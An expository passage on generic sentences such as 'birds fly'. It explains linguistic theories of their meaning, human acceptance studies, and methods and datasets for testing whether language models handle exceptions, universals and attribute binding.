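# Generic Knowledge, Exceptions and Attribute Binding in Language Models

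## What generic sentences are and what a test of them measures

A generic sentence, or generic, states a generalization about a kind without a quantifier and allows exceptions. A kind is a category that people generalize about, such as birds, chairs or nurses. A quantifier is a word such as "all", "most" or "some" that indicates how many members of the kind the speaker means. "Birds fly" is a standard example of a generic, which people say sincerely even though they know that penguins do not fly.

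Much of what people know about the world takes the form of generic sentences, so they are a natural way to test what a language model (a program trained to predict text, like the ones behind today's chatbots) has learned about it. They are also awkward to use in a test, because nobody has settled what they mean. Cohen (2022) surveys decades of theories from linguistics and philosophy in *Genericity* and warns readers not to expect definitive answers. A tester can still make some progress without a theory by starting from sentences on which most speakers agree.

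### Generics beside "all", "most" and "some"

Whether a generic sentence sounds true does not depend only on how many members of the group fit it. "Birds fly" is true, and most birds do. "Ducks lay eggs" is also true, but only mature female ducks lay them, and they are fewer than half of all ducks. People accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", even though most mosquito species are not *Anopheles* and only 7 to 9 percent of female *Anopheles* mosquitoes transmit the disease. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) takes that figure from the US public health agency. "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false, although about 85 percent of Canadians are.

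Here is what happens when a quantifier goes in front of each.

| Sentence | With "all" | With "most" | With "some" | As a generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly | false | true | true | accepted |
| Ducks lay eggs | false | false | true | accepted |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | false | false | true | accepted |
| Canadians are right-handed | false | true | true | rejected |

Generic sentences don't have the same truth conditions as sentences with quantifiers like "all", "some" or "most". A single stripeless tiger makes "all tigers are striped" false, but "tigers are striped" is still true. A single albino makes "some tigers are albinos" true, but nobody accepts "tigers are albinos". Adverbs like "usually" don't match generics either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, "books are usually paperbacks" is true while "books are paperbacks" is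 false. The same entry describes a test from the linguist Greg Carlson. If someone asks how many ravens are black, "most ravens are black" answers the question, but "ravens are black" doesn't.

Generics state regularities that are not coincidences, so a generic is more than a universal claim that allows exceptions. In one of Cohen's examples, every Supreme Court judge happens to have a prime Social Security number. "All Supreme Court judges have a prime Social Security number" is then true, but the generic "Supreme Court judges have a prime Social Security number" could still be false, because the pattern is an accident.

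People do not all agree with the verdicts in the table. Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg (2009), in *Generics, prevalence, and default inferences*, asked 29 volunteers to agree or disagree with several types of generics, and asked 17 others to estimate the prevalence of each property, meaning the share of the kind's members that have it. Volunteers agreed with sentences like "ducks lay eggs" on 85 percent of trials. They agreed with sentences about dangerous properties, like "ticks carry Lyme disease", on 75 percent, though the average estimate of prevalence for these was only 33 percent. For sentences like "Canadians are right-handed", the average estimate was 60 percent but agreement was only 43 percent, so agreement does not simply rise with prevalence. Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, ran a similar task with 56 people and found 38 percent agreement with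 this last type. A tester who marks a model wrong for accepting such a sentence would also have marked about two in five human answers wrong.

Most of the properties that belong to a kind by its nature are also common in it, so a model could pass many tests by tracking prevalence alone, as *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) points out. The odd cases, such as the sentences about ducks and mosquitoes, are also useful for detecting this, because a model that tracks only prevalence would still get "birds fly" and "tigers are striped" right.

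Generic sentences are hard to identify from grammar alone. "Tigers are striped" and "tigers are on the front lawn" have the same form, but only the first is about tigers in general. One way to tell them apart is to replace "tigers" with a wider category, such as "animals". If tigers are on the lawn, then animals are on the lawn, but the fact that tigers are striped doesn't mean that animals are. No known language has a word reserved for marking generics, the way "all" marks universals, so readers and models have to work out the intended reading from the content. Other sentences, such as "the dodo is extinct", are about the kind itself. No single dodo can be extinct, so these sentences have no exceptions, and the tests described here leave them out.

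### Exceptions, instantiations and subkinds

A subkind is a kind within a larger one, such as penguins or owls within birds. An exception to a generic is a member or subkind that lacks the property the generic states, and an instantiation is one that has it. For "birds fly", penguins are an exception and owls are an instantiation.

Exceptions to a generic do not have to be subkinds. *Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) counts newborn birds as well as penguins as exceptions to "birds fly", and a single bird with a broken wing is an exception too. The number of exceptions also varies. "Triangles have three sides" has none, while the vast majority of mosquitoes are exceptions to "mosquitoes carry malaria". A subkind can also have generics of its own. "Penguins don't fly" is a generic about penguins, and it is consistent with "birds fly" even though penguins are an exception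 to that generic.

What counts as an exception also depends on what the speaker means. "Birds can fly", said without special stress, is about birds, and penguins are exceptions. But if a child says that squirrels can fly and an adult replies "*birds* can fly", the claim is about which animals fly, and bats are the exceptions. Written test items carry no stress, so testers normally assume the unstressed reading and have to choose items for which that reading is obvious.

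### How a model turns probabilities into answers

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "so long and thanks for", where the next token is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33, and other candidates share the rest. To write text, the system draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text.

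The same numbers yield a score for a whole sentence. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed given the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are unwieldy, so researchers take logarithms and add. The log-probability of a sentence with tokens w₁ to wₙ is

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". In the textbook's example, once "all" is in place, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In natural logarithms that is −0.82 plus −0.26, which makes −1.08. Turn the sign around and the result, 1.08, is the surprisal: the less a model's probabilities favour a text, the higher its surprisal.

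A high log-probability is no certificate of truth. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer sentences tend to score lower whatever their content. Rare words pull the score down. So does a message that people seldom have occasion to express. "Cordelia went to the store" is as good a sentence as "he went to the store", but far less probable, an example from *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025). Worse, as Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, note, people tend to write down what is new or unusual and leave the obvious unsaid, and generics are full of the obvious. The usual remedy is a minimal pair: two sentences that differ in one element, of which only one is correct. "Penguins swim" and "penguins fly" share their subject, so the rarity of the word "penguins" cannot explain a difference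 between their scores. (The frequencies of "swim" and "fly" still can.)

The other way to test a model is to ask it questions. The model continues a question as it would any other text, and an answer is a probable continuation because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. Developers strengthen this tendency through instruction tuning, which is further training on many instructions paired with suitable responses. They then usually train the model to produce responses that people prefer, and to work in several steps through problems whose final answers can be checked, such as those in mathematics or logic.

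When a model reasons in writing before it answers, each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token, so the answer depends partly on that reasoning. If a model is asked whether all birds fly and first writes that penguins are flightless birds, it should then be more likely to answer "no". But when Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, prompted models to reason in writing about generics, the models that had scored above 75 percent without it lost about 11 percent in accuracy on average. Testers therefore have to treat written reasoning as a condition of the test and cannot assume that it produces a model's best performance.

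Generation pressure is the requirement that a model produce some continuation or answer even where its information is weak or points to an exception. The pressure starts with how models generate text, since the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to one and the system draws from them whether or not any candidate is good. A model can write "I don't know" only if those words are a probable continuation, and testers often rule out even that answer. Kirkpatrick and Sterken, for example, instructed models to answer only "yes" or "no".

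Khemlani and colleagues told volunteers that Quacky is a duck and asked them to rate the statement "Quacky lays eggs" on a seven-point scale whose midpoint was "I couldn't possibly tell". The midpoint is the sensible answer, since Quacky may well be male, yet people chose the "true" side of the scale 74 percent of the time for statements of this type. People, then, also fall back on the typical property, though removing the "couldn't tell" option may well make models do so more often.

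### Three errors that look alike

Property inheritance means concluding that a member or subkind has a property because its kind does. It lets people draw conclusions about birds they have never encountered. For example, it is reasonable to conclude from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies. This is default reasoning, in which a conclusion holds unless further information shows the case to be exceptional. If we learn that Tweety is a penguin, we have to withdraw the conclusion. A model that writes that penguins fly has applied this usually reasonable inference to an exception.

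This test measures whether specific information about an exception overrides the general pattern in a model's answers. A model that answers wrongly may never have learned that penguins are flightless, or it may have learned this and still produced the typical property. One way to tell which is to supply the fact. Kirkpatrick and Sterken include a reasoning pattern whose premises state that birds fly, that penguins don't, that all penguins are birds and that Tweety is a penguin. If a model still concludes that Tweety flies, missing information about penguins can't explain the error.

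Accepting "all birds fly" is a different mistake, that of reading a generic as a universal. A test for it checks whether the model distinguishes a generalization that tolerates exceptions from one that does not, and a model could answer every question about penguins correctly and still fail. A model that equates "birds fly" with "all birds fly" may accept both or, when reminded of penguins, reject both. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) describes a test for the second pattern. The prompt states that penguins don't fly and then asks whether "birds fly" is true. The right answer is still yes. In control versions, the opening sentence instead gives an instantiation ("owls fly") or an irrelevant fact (that hoes can be used to cut grass), so the tester can see whether the exception changed the answer or whether any added sentence would have.

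Anyone using this test also has to decide whether to score a model against logic or against human answers. In the experiment by Leslie and colleagues, people accepted false universals of the "all ducks lay eggs" type 51 percent of the time. A model that accepts half of them is making logical errors, but about as often as the volunteers did. Those errors matter to someone who wants a reliable assistant, while someone who wants a model of human thinking will care more about how closely its answers match people's.

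The remaining error needs a context that names at least two kinds. For example, a prompt adapted from Kirkpatrick and Sterken states that birds fly, whales swim and Tweety is a bird. A model that answers "Tweety swims" has attached a property to the wrong kind, though it may have learned plenty about both birds and whales. It has failed at attribute binding, which means keeping track of which property belongs to which kind or individual when the context includes several. A test of binding should show whether the model connects each property with its own kind or merely picks up a nearby one. Familiar animals make this hard to establish, because a model can answer "Tweety flies" from what it learned in training, without using the prompt. The tester also has to ask about swimming, because a question about flying alone would not reveal the swap.

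A single wrong answer can fit more than one of these descriptions. If a model reads "owls fly" and "penguins swim" and then answers yes when asked whether penguins fly, it may have applied the typical property of birds to penguins, or it may have attached the owls' property to them. Replacing "owls fly" with the sentence about hoes would help to decide between these explanations. If the model still answers yes, the sentence about owls had little effect on its original answer.

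## Deciding which generic sentences count as correct

Marking a model's answers requires an answer key, and there is no agreed one for generics. Some items are easy to mark, such as "penguins fly", which everyone rejects. But a useful test also needs items like "ducks lay eggs" and "books are paperbacks". Theories of generics differ on whether such sentences are true, and ordinary speakers sometimes disagree with the theorists.

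### Why a majority is not enough

The simplest answer key would count a generic as true when more than half of the kind's members have the property. That rule wrongly rejects "ducks lay eggs" and wrongly accepts "Canadians are right-handed". Changing the cutoff doesn't fix the problem, as an example from *The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2016) shows. "Robins lay eggs" sounds true and "robins are female" does not, yet about half of all robins fit each sentence. A rule based on prevalence alone must therefore count both as true or both as false.

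The philosopher Bernhard Nickel pointed out a different kind of problem with "Elephants live in Africa and Asia." The sentence seems to mean that elephants live in Africa and that elephants live in Asia. If each of these claims required a majority of elephants to live there, some elephants would have to live on both continents.

It is also hard to set a cutoff for how many members of a kind must have a property before the generic sentence is true. Ryu, Yang and Park (2022) adapt the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap in *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*. If "cats like milk" is true when every cat likes milk, it is surely still true when 99 percent do. Repeating that step eventually makes the sentence true when only 1 percent do, which is absurd. They conclude that acceptance comes in degrees, so they ask people for ratings on a scale.

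Some generic sentences are true without any instances to count. "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica" is true if that is her job, even if no such mail has ever arrived. That sentence is about one person's duties, but "bishops move diagonally" is similar. It is true because of the rules of chess, regardless of how many such moves players have made.

Many linguists have tried to settle the structure of generic sentences without specifying how often a property must hold for the sentence to be true. Carlson's 1977 theory treats "cats" as the name of a kind and adds a silent operator, which turns a property of individual cats into a property of the kind. The kind has the property when its members show it regularly enough, but Carlson declined to specify how regularly that is. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a theory of meaning should state that "John is red"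 is true if John is red, but it doesn't have to explain how to find out whether he is.

Carlson later gave up this operator for one with two slots, usually written Gen, which Manfred Krifka and colleagues also adopted in their 1995 introduction to the subject. "Ravens are black" then has this form:

Gen x [x is a raven] [x is black]

The left-hand bracket contains what the generalization is about, and the right-hand bracket contains the property. The best argument for having two brackets is that they capture ambiguities. "Typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific" can mean that typhoons in general come from there, or that the area is one where typhoons form. The first reading puts typhoons in the left-hand bracket, and the second puts the place there. This matters for testing because a typhoon that forms somewhere else is an exception only on the first reading.

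The operator Gen can't settle which generic sentences are correct, though, until someone specifies what it means. Reading it as "most" seems to work for "a cat has a tail" but fails for "mosquitoes carry malaria". Allaway and colleagues sensibly use Gen only to work out what would count as an exception to a sentence, and expressly make no claim about what Gen means. The philosopher David Liebesman rejects the operator and holds that "tigers have stripes" simply attributes stripes to tigers as a kind. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* cites a 2026 argument, based on language models, that no single quantifier preserves a generic's meaning.

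### Comparing a kind with its alternatives

In the 1990s, Cohen proposed keeping proportions but choosing more carefully what to compare. His theory gives generics two readings, and both depend on alternatives.

On the absolute reading, we count only the members of the kind that have the property or a relevant alternative to it, and the sentence is true if more than half of those have the property itself. For "tigers are striped", the alternatives are plain or spotted coats. For "ducks lay eggs", the alternatives are other ways of producing young, such as live birth. Male ducks don't produce young in any of these ways, so they aren't counted, and the sentence comes out true. For "ducks are female", the alternative is being male, so every duck is counted, only about half are female, and the sentence comes out false. This is an improvement on the majority rule, which doesn't separate the two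 duck sentences.

On the relative reading, a generic is true if members of the kind are more likely to have the property than members of the alternative kinds. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is therefore true, because mosquitoes are more likely to carry it than other insects are, even though few of them do. "Canadians are right-handed" is false, because Canadians are no more likely to be right-handed than anyone else.

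The sentence "bees are sterile" is true on both the absolute and the relative reading. Most bees in a colony are sterile workers, and a bee picked at random is more likely to be sterile than another insect picked at random. But Allaway and colleagues offer the sentence as a generic that people don't accept, so something besides proportions seems to matter. Perhaps people reject it because a species made up of sterile animals would soon die out, so sterility can't be what bees are like in general.

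### Properties that belong to the kind

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, who helped run the experiments on ducks and ticks, argues that generics express the mind's default way of generalizing, which infants have before they learn any quantifiers. This default is sensitive to characteristic and striking properties. She calls a property characteristic if it fills in a detail we expect to learn about any kind of a given sort, such as how a species of animal moves. Striking properties are dangerous or otherwise remarkable, such as carrying a deadly virus.

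A generic sentence about a characteristic or striking property is true if some members of the kind have the property and the others merely lack it. "Ducks lay eggs" is true because drakes merely lack the ability to lay eggs. This rule doesn't cover "ducks are female", because drakes have a rival property, being male. If a property is neither characteristic nor striking, such as the redness of barns, nearly all members must have it for the generic to be true.

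Some good evidence supports Leslie's view. Tessler and Goodman, who defend a rival theory, report that young children understand generics almost as adults do, long before they master quantifiers. Adults who learn that "most spiders shed their skin" tend to remember it later as "spiders shed their skin", but they don't tend to remember generics as "most" statements. People's tendency to accept "all ducks lay eggs" also fits the view. *Lions, flowers and the Romans*, a study of plurals in context, finds this approach more convincing than theories based on quantifiers or probability, and adds that a speaker's knowledge and perspective help to determine which exceptions are negligible.

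The sentence "elephants live in Africa" is a problem here too. Asian elephants have a different home rather than merely lacking one in Africa, so the sentence doesn't qualify for the concession. It also isn't true that nearly all elephants live in Africa, so the rule, applied strictly, makes the sentence false. The philosopher Rachel Sterken raises a deeper objection. She argues that people accept some generics about striking properties only because of a cognitive bias. If she is right, "ticks carry Lyme disease" could be false even though most people agree with it, and an answer key based on agreement would reward models for sharing the bias.

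Sandeep Prasada and colleagues distinguish two types of property in the generics that people accept. Some properties belong to a thing because of the kind of thing it is. These are called characteristic properties from here on, though psychologists also call them principled. Others are merely statistical, meaning only that members of the kind often have them. Experimenters tell the two apart by adding a "because" clause to the generic. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) had 84 Americans rate 208 generics from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9, and the claim that airplanes have wings because they are airplanes averaged 2.6. For "Airplanes have passengers", the same change lowered the average from 1.8 to 0.6. The gap between the two types of property remained when the researchers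 controlled for prevalence, so it doesn't arise only because characteristic properties are more common.

Prasada's distinction helps explain why people reject "humans are over three years old" even though it is true of almost every human. Being over three is not part of being human. But an answer key that accepted only characteristic properties would be far too strict. People accept "cars have radios" and "mosquitoes carry malaria", even though they deny that carrying malaria is one aspect of being a mosquito. The distinction is better at sorting true generics into types than at separating true generics from false ones.

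### What a listener would learn

Tessler and Goodman return to prevalence, but ask how much a listener would learn from a generic sentence. They assume that a generic is true when prevalence exceeds some threshold, and that this threshold is vague, like the one for "tall". The listener doesn't know the threshold and treats every value as equally likely, but has expectations about how common the property is across kinds. A speaker who knows the true prevalence chooses between saying the generic and staying silent, and tends to choose whichever leaves the listener with the more accurate belief.

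Here is a small example with made-up numbers. Suppose that in 40 percent of animal kinds half the members lay eggs, and in the other 60 percent none do. A listener who hears nothing about ducks gives a probability of 0.4 to the truth, which is that half of them lay eggs. Now the speaker utters "ducks lay eggs". If no ducks laid eggs, the sentence would be false for every threshold. If half do, it is true for half of the possible thresholds. Multiplying each expectation by the chance that the sentence is true gives

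- no ducks lay eggs: 0.6 × 0 = 0
- half of ducks lay eggs: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

Only one possibility survives, so after rescaling the listener gives the truth a probability of 1. The speaker's preference for the generic is its share of the total:

1 / (1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.71

For "ducks are female", suppose that every kind of animal is half female. The listener gives this proportion a probability of 1 both before and after hearing the sentence. The speaker's preference for saying the sentence is then 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, which means the speaker has no reason to prefer saying it to not saying it. On this account, "ducks are female" isn't worth saying because the listener learns nothing from it, though it isn't exactly false.

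These figures assume that the speaker chooses between the two options in proportion to their probabilities. Tessler and Goodman include an exponent on both probabilities that controls how strongly the speaker favours the better option. Raising this exponent from 1 to 2 moves the egg sentence to about 0.86 and leaves the sentence about being female at 0.5.

The same arithmetic handles rare properties, as the table shows, again with made-up expectations.

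| Sentence | What the listener expects of a kind | Probability of the truth after silence | After the generic | Preference for the generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks lay eggs | 60%: no members; 40%: half | 0.4 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Ducks are female | always half | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria (true of one in twenty) | 98%: no members; 2%: one in twenty | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Kangaroos have spots (true of one in twenty) | 60%: no members; 5%: one in twenty; 35%: nineteen in twenty | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.13 |

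The mosquito and kangaroo sentences describe equally prevalent properties here but get opposite results. When a kind of animal has spots, nearly all its members usually have them, so someone who heard "kangaroos have spots" would assume that nearly all kangaroos do. The sentence would mislead the listener, so the speaker usually stays silent.

This theory is attractive because it needs no list of special properties, and Tessler and Goodman found that its predictions closely matched people's judgements of generics, habits such as "John runs" and causal claims. But it seems to share Cohen's problem with the bees. If one insect kind in a hundred is mostly sterile and the rest not at all, the theory predicts a preference of 0.99 for "bees are sterile". The best reply is that prevalence in this theory means what people expect of the next bee they meet, and many people may not expect it to be sterile.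 This definition also explains the example of Mary and her mail, since we expect her to handle any that comes. It also makes the theory's predictions depend on people's beliefs, which may be wrong and which a tester has to measure before using the theory.

### What people accept

Ryu and colleagues did measure such beliefs. They had 360 people rate the acceptability of 84 generics from Prasada's work. Another 96 people rated prevalence and cue validity, which is how likely a thing with the property is to belong to the kind. For "ducks lay eggs", the prevalence question was how likely a duck is to lay eggs, and the cue validity question was how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck.

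Cue validity depends heavily on the comparison group. A thing that wears a dress is probably not a doll, but a toy that wears a dress probably is. Ryu and colleagues therefore asked people which wider category they had in mind for each sentence and used the most common answer.

Twenty of the sentences place one kind inside another, such as "dogs are mammals", and for these acceptance mostly followed prevalence. For the 64 that describe a feature, both factors counted, and Ryu and colleagues fitted this equation to the average ratings:

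A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is acceptance, from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). P is prevalence, from 0 to 100. C is cue validity, from −3 (very unlikely) to +3 (very likely).

For example, a rare property that is a strong sign of the kind might have P = 10 and C = 2.5. The equation then gives −1.81 + 0.40 + 2.90 − 0.25 = 1.24, so people should accept the sentence. A property that half the members have but that is a poor sign of the kind might have P = 50 and C = −1. The result is then −1.81 + 2.00 − 1.16 + 0.50 = −0.47, so people should mildly reject the sentence.

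The last term makes each factor matter less when the other is high. Raising prevalence by ten points adds 0.5 to acceptance when C is −1, but only 0.15 when C is 2.5. All 30 sentences with high cue validity had positive average ratings, even when people estimated prevalence as low as 24 percent.

Putting the average ratings for some familiar sentences into the equation shows where it works and where it doesn't.

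| Sentence | Prevalence | Cue validity | Acceptance from the equation | Acceptance by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks are female | 52 | −0.91 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Ducks lay eggs | 70 | 0.54 | 1.24 | 2.76 |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 24 | 2.26 | 1.22 | 2.26 |
| Canadians are right-handed | 72 | −0.29 | 0.95 | −0.87 |
| Engineers are male | 69 | 0.38 | 1.14 | −1.29 |

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* finds that prevalence and cue validity explain 55 percent of the variance in people's ratings, and that language models combine the two in a similar way, though less clearly. The equation's coefficients are rounded, but rounding can't explain an error of more than two points on a seven-point scale. Ryu and colleagues noticed that the generics their volunteers rejected despite a prevalence above 60 were all about people. They suggest that we think of counterexamples more easily for people,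 or are reluctant to stereotype them. That may be part of it, but the volunteers readily accepted "US presidents are over 35" (2.38). The law requires that of presidents, whereas nothing about being Canadian makes anyone right-handed, so Prasada's distinction seems to explain more here.

The prevalence ratings are odd as well, and they show that people don't rely on accurate biological facts when they judge a generic. People thought a duck more likely to lay eggs (70) than to be female (52), which is impossible, since only female ducks lay eggs. They also put the chance that a mosquito carries malaria at 24 percent, many times the true figure.

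Agreement with a familiar generic can also have more than one possible cause. Carrying malaria is dangerous and is more common in mosquitoes than in other animals, so we can't tell from agreement with "mosquitoes carry malaria" which of the two matters. Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, separated them by inventing groups of aliens. Belgian students saw how many members of two groups had some feature and rated, from −3 to +3, whether a generic about one of them, the target group, was a justifiable conclusion. About 25, 50 or 75 percent of the target group had the feature. In the other group, the feature was about 20 percentage points less common, equally common or about 20 points more common. Half of the features were dangerous. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and analysed the answers of 175 students.

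Prevalence in the target group had the largest effect on ratings. The average rose from −1.31 at 25 percent to −0.16 at 50 percent and 1.40 at 75 percent. The comparison with the other group had a much smaller effect, moving the average from −0.15 to 0.11. Danger made a difference only at 50 percent, where it raised the rating from −0.23 to −0.09. On Leslie's view, danger should matter most at low prevalence, but it had no effect at 25 percent.

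That result seems hard to reconcile with a theory that three of the same researchers published in the same year. In *Why boys cry and don't cry*, Hoorens, Hermans and Bruckmüller (2026) argue that people by default compare the kind with an alternative, and rely on prevalence within the kind only when no alternative comes to mind. The students always had an alternative to compare the aliens with, but it barely affected their ratings. However, the comparison had little room to affect them, because the groups differed by about 20 points at most, while prevalence in the target group varied by 50. The students were also asked whether data justified a conclusion, which may encourage people to count. Comparison could still matter a great deal for generics about mosquitoes.

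Hoorens and colleagues also warn that people answering any survey of this kind may read a generic as a norm. Someone who answers "false" to "boys don't cry" may be objecting to a rule about how boys should behave, and the answer is then weak evidence of how often they think boys cry.

### Choosing the key

A tester can mark a model's answers against biological and other facts, the judgments of linguists and philosophers, or ratings by ordinary people. Suppose a model accepts every sentence below except the one about Canadians. The human ratings are from Ryu and colleagues, and a positive average counts as acceptance.

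| Sentence | True of most members? | Textbook verdict | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards have spots | yes | accept | 2.68 |
| Ducks lay eggs | no | accept | 2.76 |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | no | accept | 2.26 |
| Books are paperbacks | yes | reject | 0.97 |
| Canadians are right-handed | yes | reject | −0.87 |

The same five answers score two out of five when marked against what is true of most members of each kind, four against textbooks, and five against people's judgments.

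Facts are a poor answer key for generic sentences, because someone still has to choose a rule for turning prevalence into a verdict. They are the right answer key for questions about exceptions and universals, such as whether penguins fly or whether all ducks lay eggs. Those answers depend on biology and logic, and human agreement is a bad guide to them because people often accept false universals.

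Textbook verdicts come with reasons that a tester can use to defend an item. But they rest on the intuitions of a few specialists, which can differ from other people's, as with "books are paperbacks". In a survey by Mirabile, Van Rooij and Schulz (2024), people endorsed at least some standard examples from the linguistic literature less than theorists had assumed. A model that disagrees with the textbook on such an item may be agreeing with most speakers.

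Human ratings are the natural standard for testing whether a model judges generics as people do. But they also reflect people's mistakes and moral reservations, so a model could score lower for accurately representing how few mosquitoes carry malaria. Correlation with the average human ratings shows whether the model puts the sentences in roughly the same order as people do, but a model that rated every sentence exactly one point above the human average would still correlate perfectly.

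Dropping every sentence on which the keys disagree would leave only the leopard sentences in the table, and a model could get those right by tracking prevalence alone.

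## Building the test items and putting the question

The 84 sentences that Ryu and colleagues rated are enough for a rough comparison between models and people, but too few to draw many conclusions about any one model. Researchers have therefore collected or generated thousands, and even millions, of generics. They have also had to find the exceptions, which people seldom write down, and decide how to question the models.

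### Where the generics come from

*MGen* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2025) reviews the existing collections. GenericsKB, which Sumithra Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues released in 2020, consists mostly of sentences that people wrote. The team used 27 handwritten rules to find 3.5 million candidates in Wikipedia and other text. They labelled some of these by hand and trained a classifier on the labels to pick out the best 774,621. They then added 246,247 sentences assembled from databases of facts.

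Gen-A-tomic is much larger, with more than 8 million sentences, but GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, generated all of them. People may never have had a reason to say some of these sentences, so a tester can't assume that speakers would accept them.

ConGen comes from *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same four researchers. They wanted sentences from real use, with the surrounding text, and they found GenericsKB noisy. For example, it includes "some aardvarks dig holes", although aardvarks generally dig holes. ConGen has 2,873 sentences from web pages and Reddit comments. Of these, 970 are generics, such as "yellow potatoes have white flowers", and the rest contain "all", "most" or "some". The first author labelled most of the sentences alone, so ConGen partly reflects one person's judgment of what a generic is.

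| Collection | Size | Who wrote the sentences | Surrounding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericsKB (best sentences) | about 1 million | mostly people | yes |
| Gen-A-tomic | over 8 million | a language model | no |
| ConGen | 2,873 | people | yes |
| MGen | 4.1 million | people | yes |

MGen shows how unusual the textbook examples are. Its generics average almost 17 words, and the most common word in them is "people". Tests about birds and tigers are easier to write, but a model that does well on them may do badly on the generics that people use most.

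Natural sentences are harder to score, though. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, the 2026 study that compared models' ratings with those of Ryu's volunteers, also used ConGen. When twelve models estimated prevalence for sentences that place one kind inside another, their estimates had an average correlation of 0.92 on Ryu's items but only 0.57 on ConGen's. ConGen includes sentences like "rabbits are hind gut fermenters", and it is not obvious how to estimate their prevalence. Nobody has collected human acceptability ratings for ConGen, so *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* could only check whether models followed the pattern found in people's ratings of other sentences.

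Another drawback of public text is that models may have trained on it. ConGen uses Reddit comments from 2024 because the models being tested had not seen them, but newer models may well have.

### Where the exceptions come from

Databases of common knowledge might include the fact that birds fly, but they rarely list newborn birds as an exception. A tester can instead use property norms, which are lists of the properties that volunteers give when asked to describe a kind. The tester can look up every bird in the norms and treat the ones without "can fly" as exceptions.

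Volunteers leave out many true properties. One widely used set, the CSLB norms, contains the answers of 123 people about 638 everyday concepts. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) reports that these people mentioned "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals. Earlier studies had counted a property as false for a concept if nobody mentioned it. Under that rule, a model that correctly labels all 152 animals as able to breathe scores 4 percent, and a model that labels them all as unable to breathe scores 96 percent.

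People who describe a dog probably don't think of breathing, because it doesn't set dogs apart. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) adds that norms favour properties that are easy to put into words. *Feature2Vec* (2019) trained a system to predict the properties in norms and found that many of the system's apparently wrong predictions were reasonable.

Researchers have repaired the norms in several ways. Misra and colleagues used a version extended by hand to cover 521 concepts and 3,645 properties. *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (2018) added human-verified negative examples, so that "false" meant more than "not mentioned". *Seeing What Tastes Good* used a language model to fill in properties for 1,854 concepts, and checked that the result still included the properties in an older set of norms. That check would catch a true property that the model had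 dropped, but not a false one that it had added. A similar model tested against these norms may make the same mistakes as the model that filled them in.

In *Know your exceptions*, Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024) distinguish three possibilities when a generalization and a particular case disagree: the generalization may be false, the information about the case may be wrong, or both may be correct. The case is an exception only if both are correct. A penguin is an exception to "birds fly" but a counterexample to "all birds fly". If the norms list a dog as unable to breathe, the dog is neither, because the norms are wrong.

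In *Penguins Don't Fly*, Allaway and colleagues generated exceptions instead. They gave GPT-2 the start of a sentence, such as "penguins can't", and forced it to continue with a word like "fly". Classifiers trained on human judgments then removed output that was false, too vague ("birds can do things") or irrelevant. This produced 12,562 instantiations and 6,297 exceptions for about 650 generics.

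Their later system, ExempliFI, produced about 370,000 instantiations and exceptions for about 17,000 generics. Some, such as "ostriches can't fly", require knowledge of the kind of bird, while others, such as "a bird with a broken wing cannot fly", can be worked out without it. Allaway and colleagues had people check only a sample, so individual items may be wrong. They used the data to test whether models treat generics as universals and whether exceptions change models' conclusions.

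ExempliFI also fixes a problem with the earlier system, which could count a type of flight that birds can't manage, such as flying above 20,000 feet, as an exception to "birds can fly". The new system starts from which word the speaker stresses. In the two-part notation, the unstressed sentence is

Gen x [x is a bird] [x can fly]

An exception fits the left-hand bracket but not the right-hand one. Stress, as in "BIRDS can fly", swaps the contents of the brackets:

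Gen x [x can fly] [x is a bird]

That is why the exceptions are now bats rather than penguins. ExempliFI generates exceptions for several readings of each generic, so a tester who assumes the unstressed reading has to leave out the bats.

### Making the right answer harder to guess

A model can choose correctly for the wrong reason. *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous* gives the example of a classifier that seems to recognize which things have wheels. If the things without wheels are all foods, animals and plants, the classifier may have learned only to recognize vehicles.

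The remedy is to use wrong answers that resemble the right one. For "has striped patterns", where the right answer is a zebra, Misra and colleagues paired it with

- a horse, which is close to it in a classification of animals
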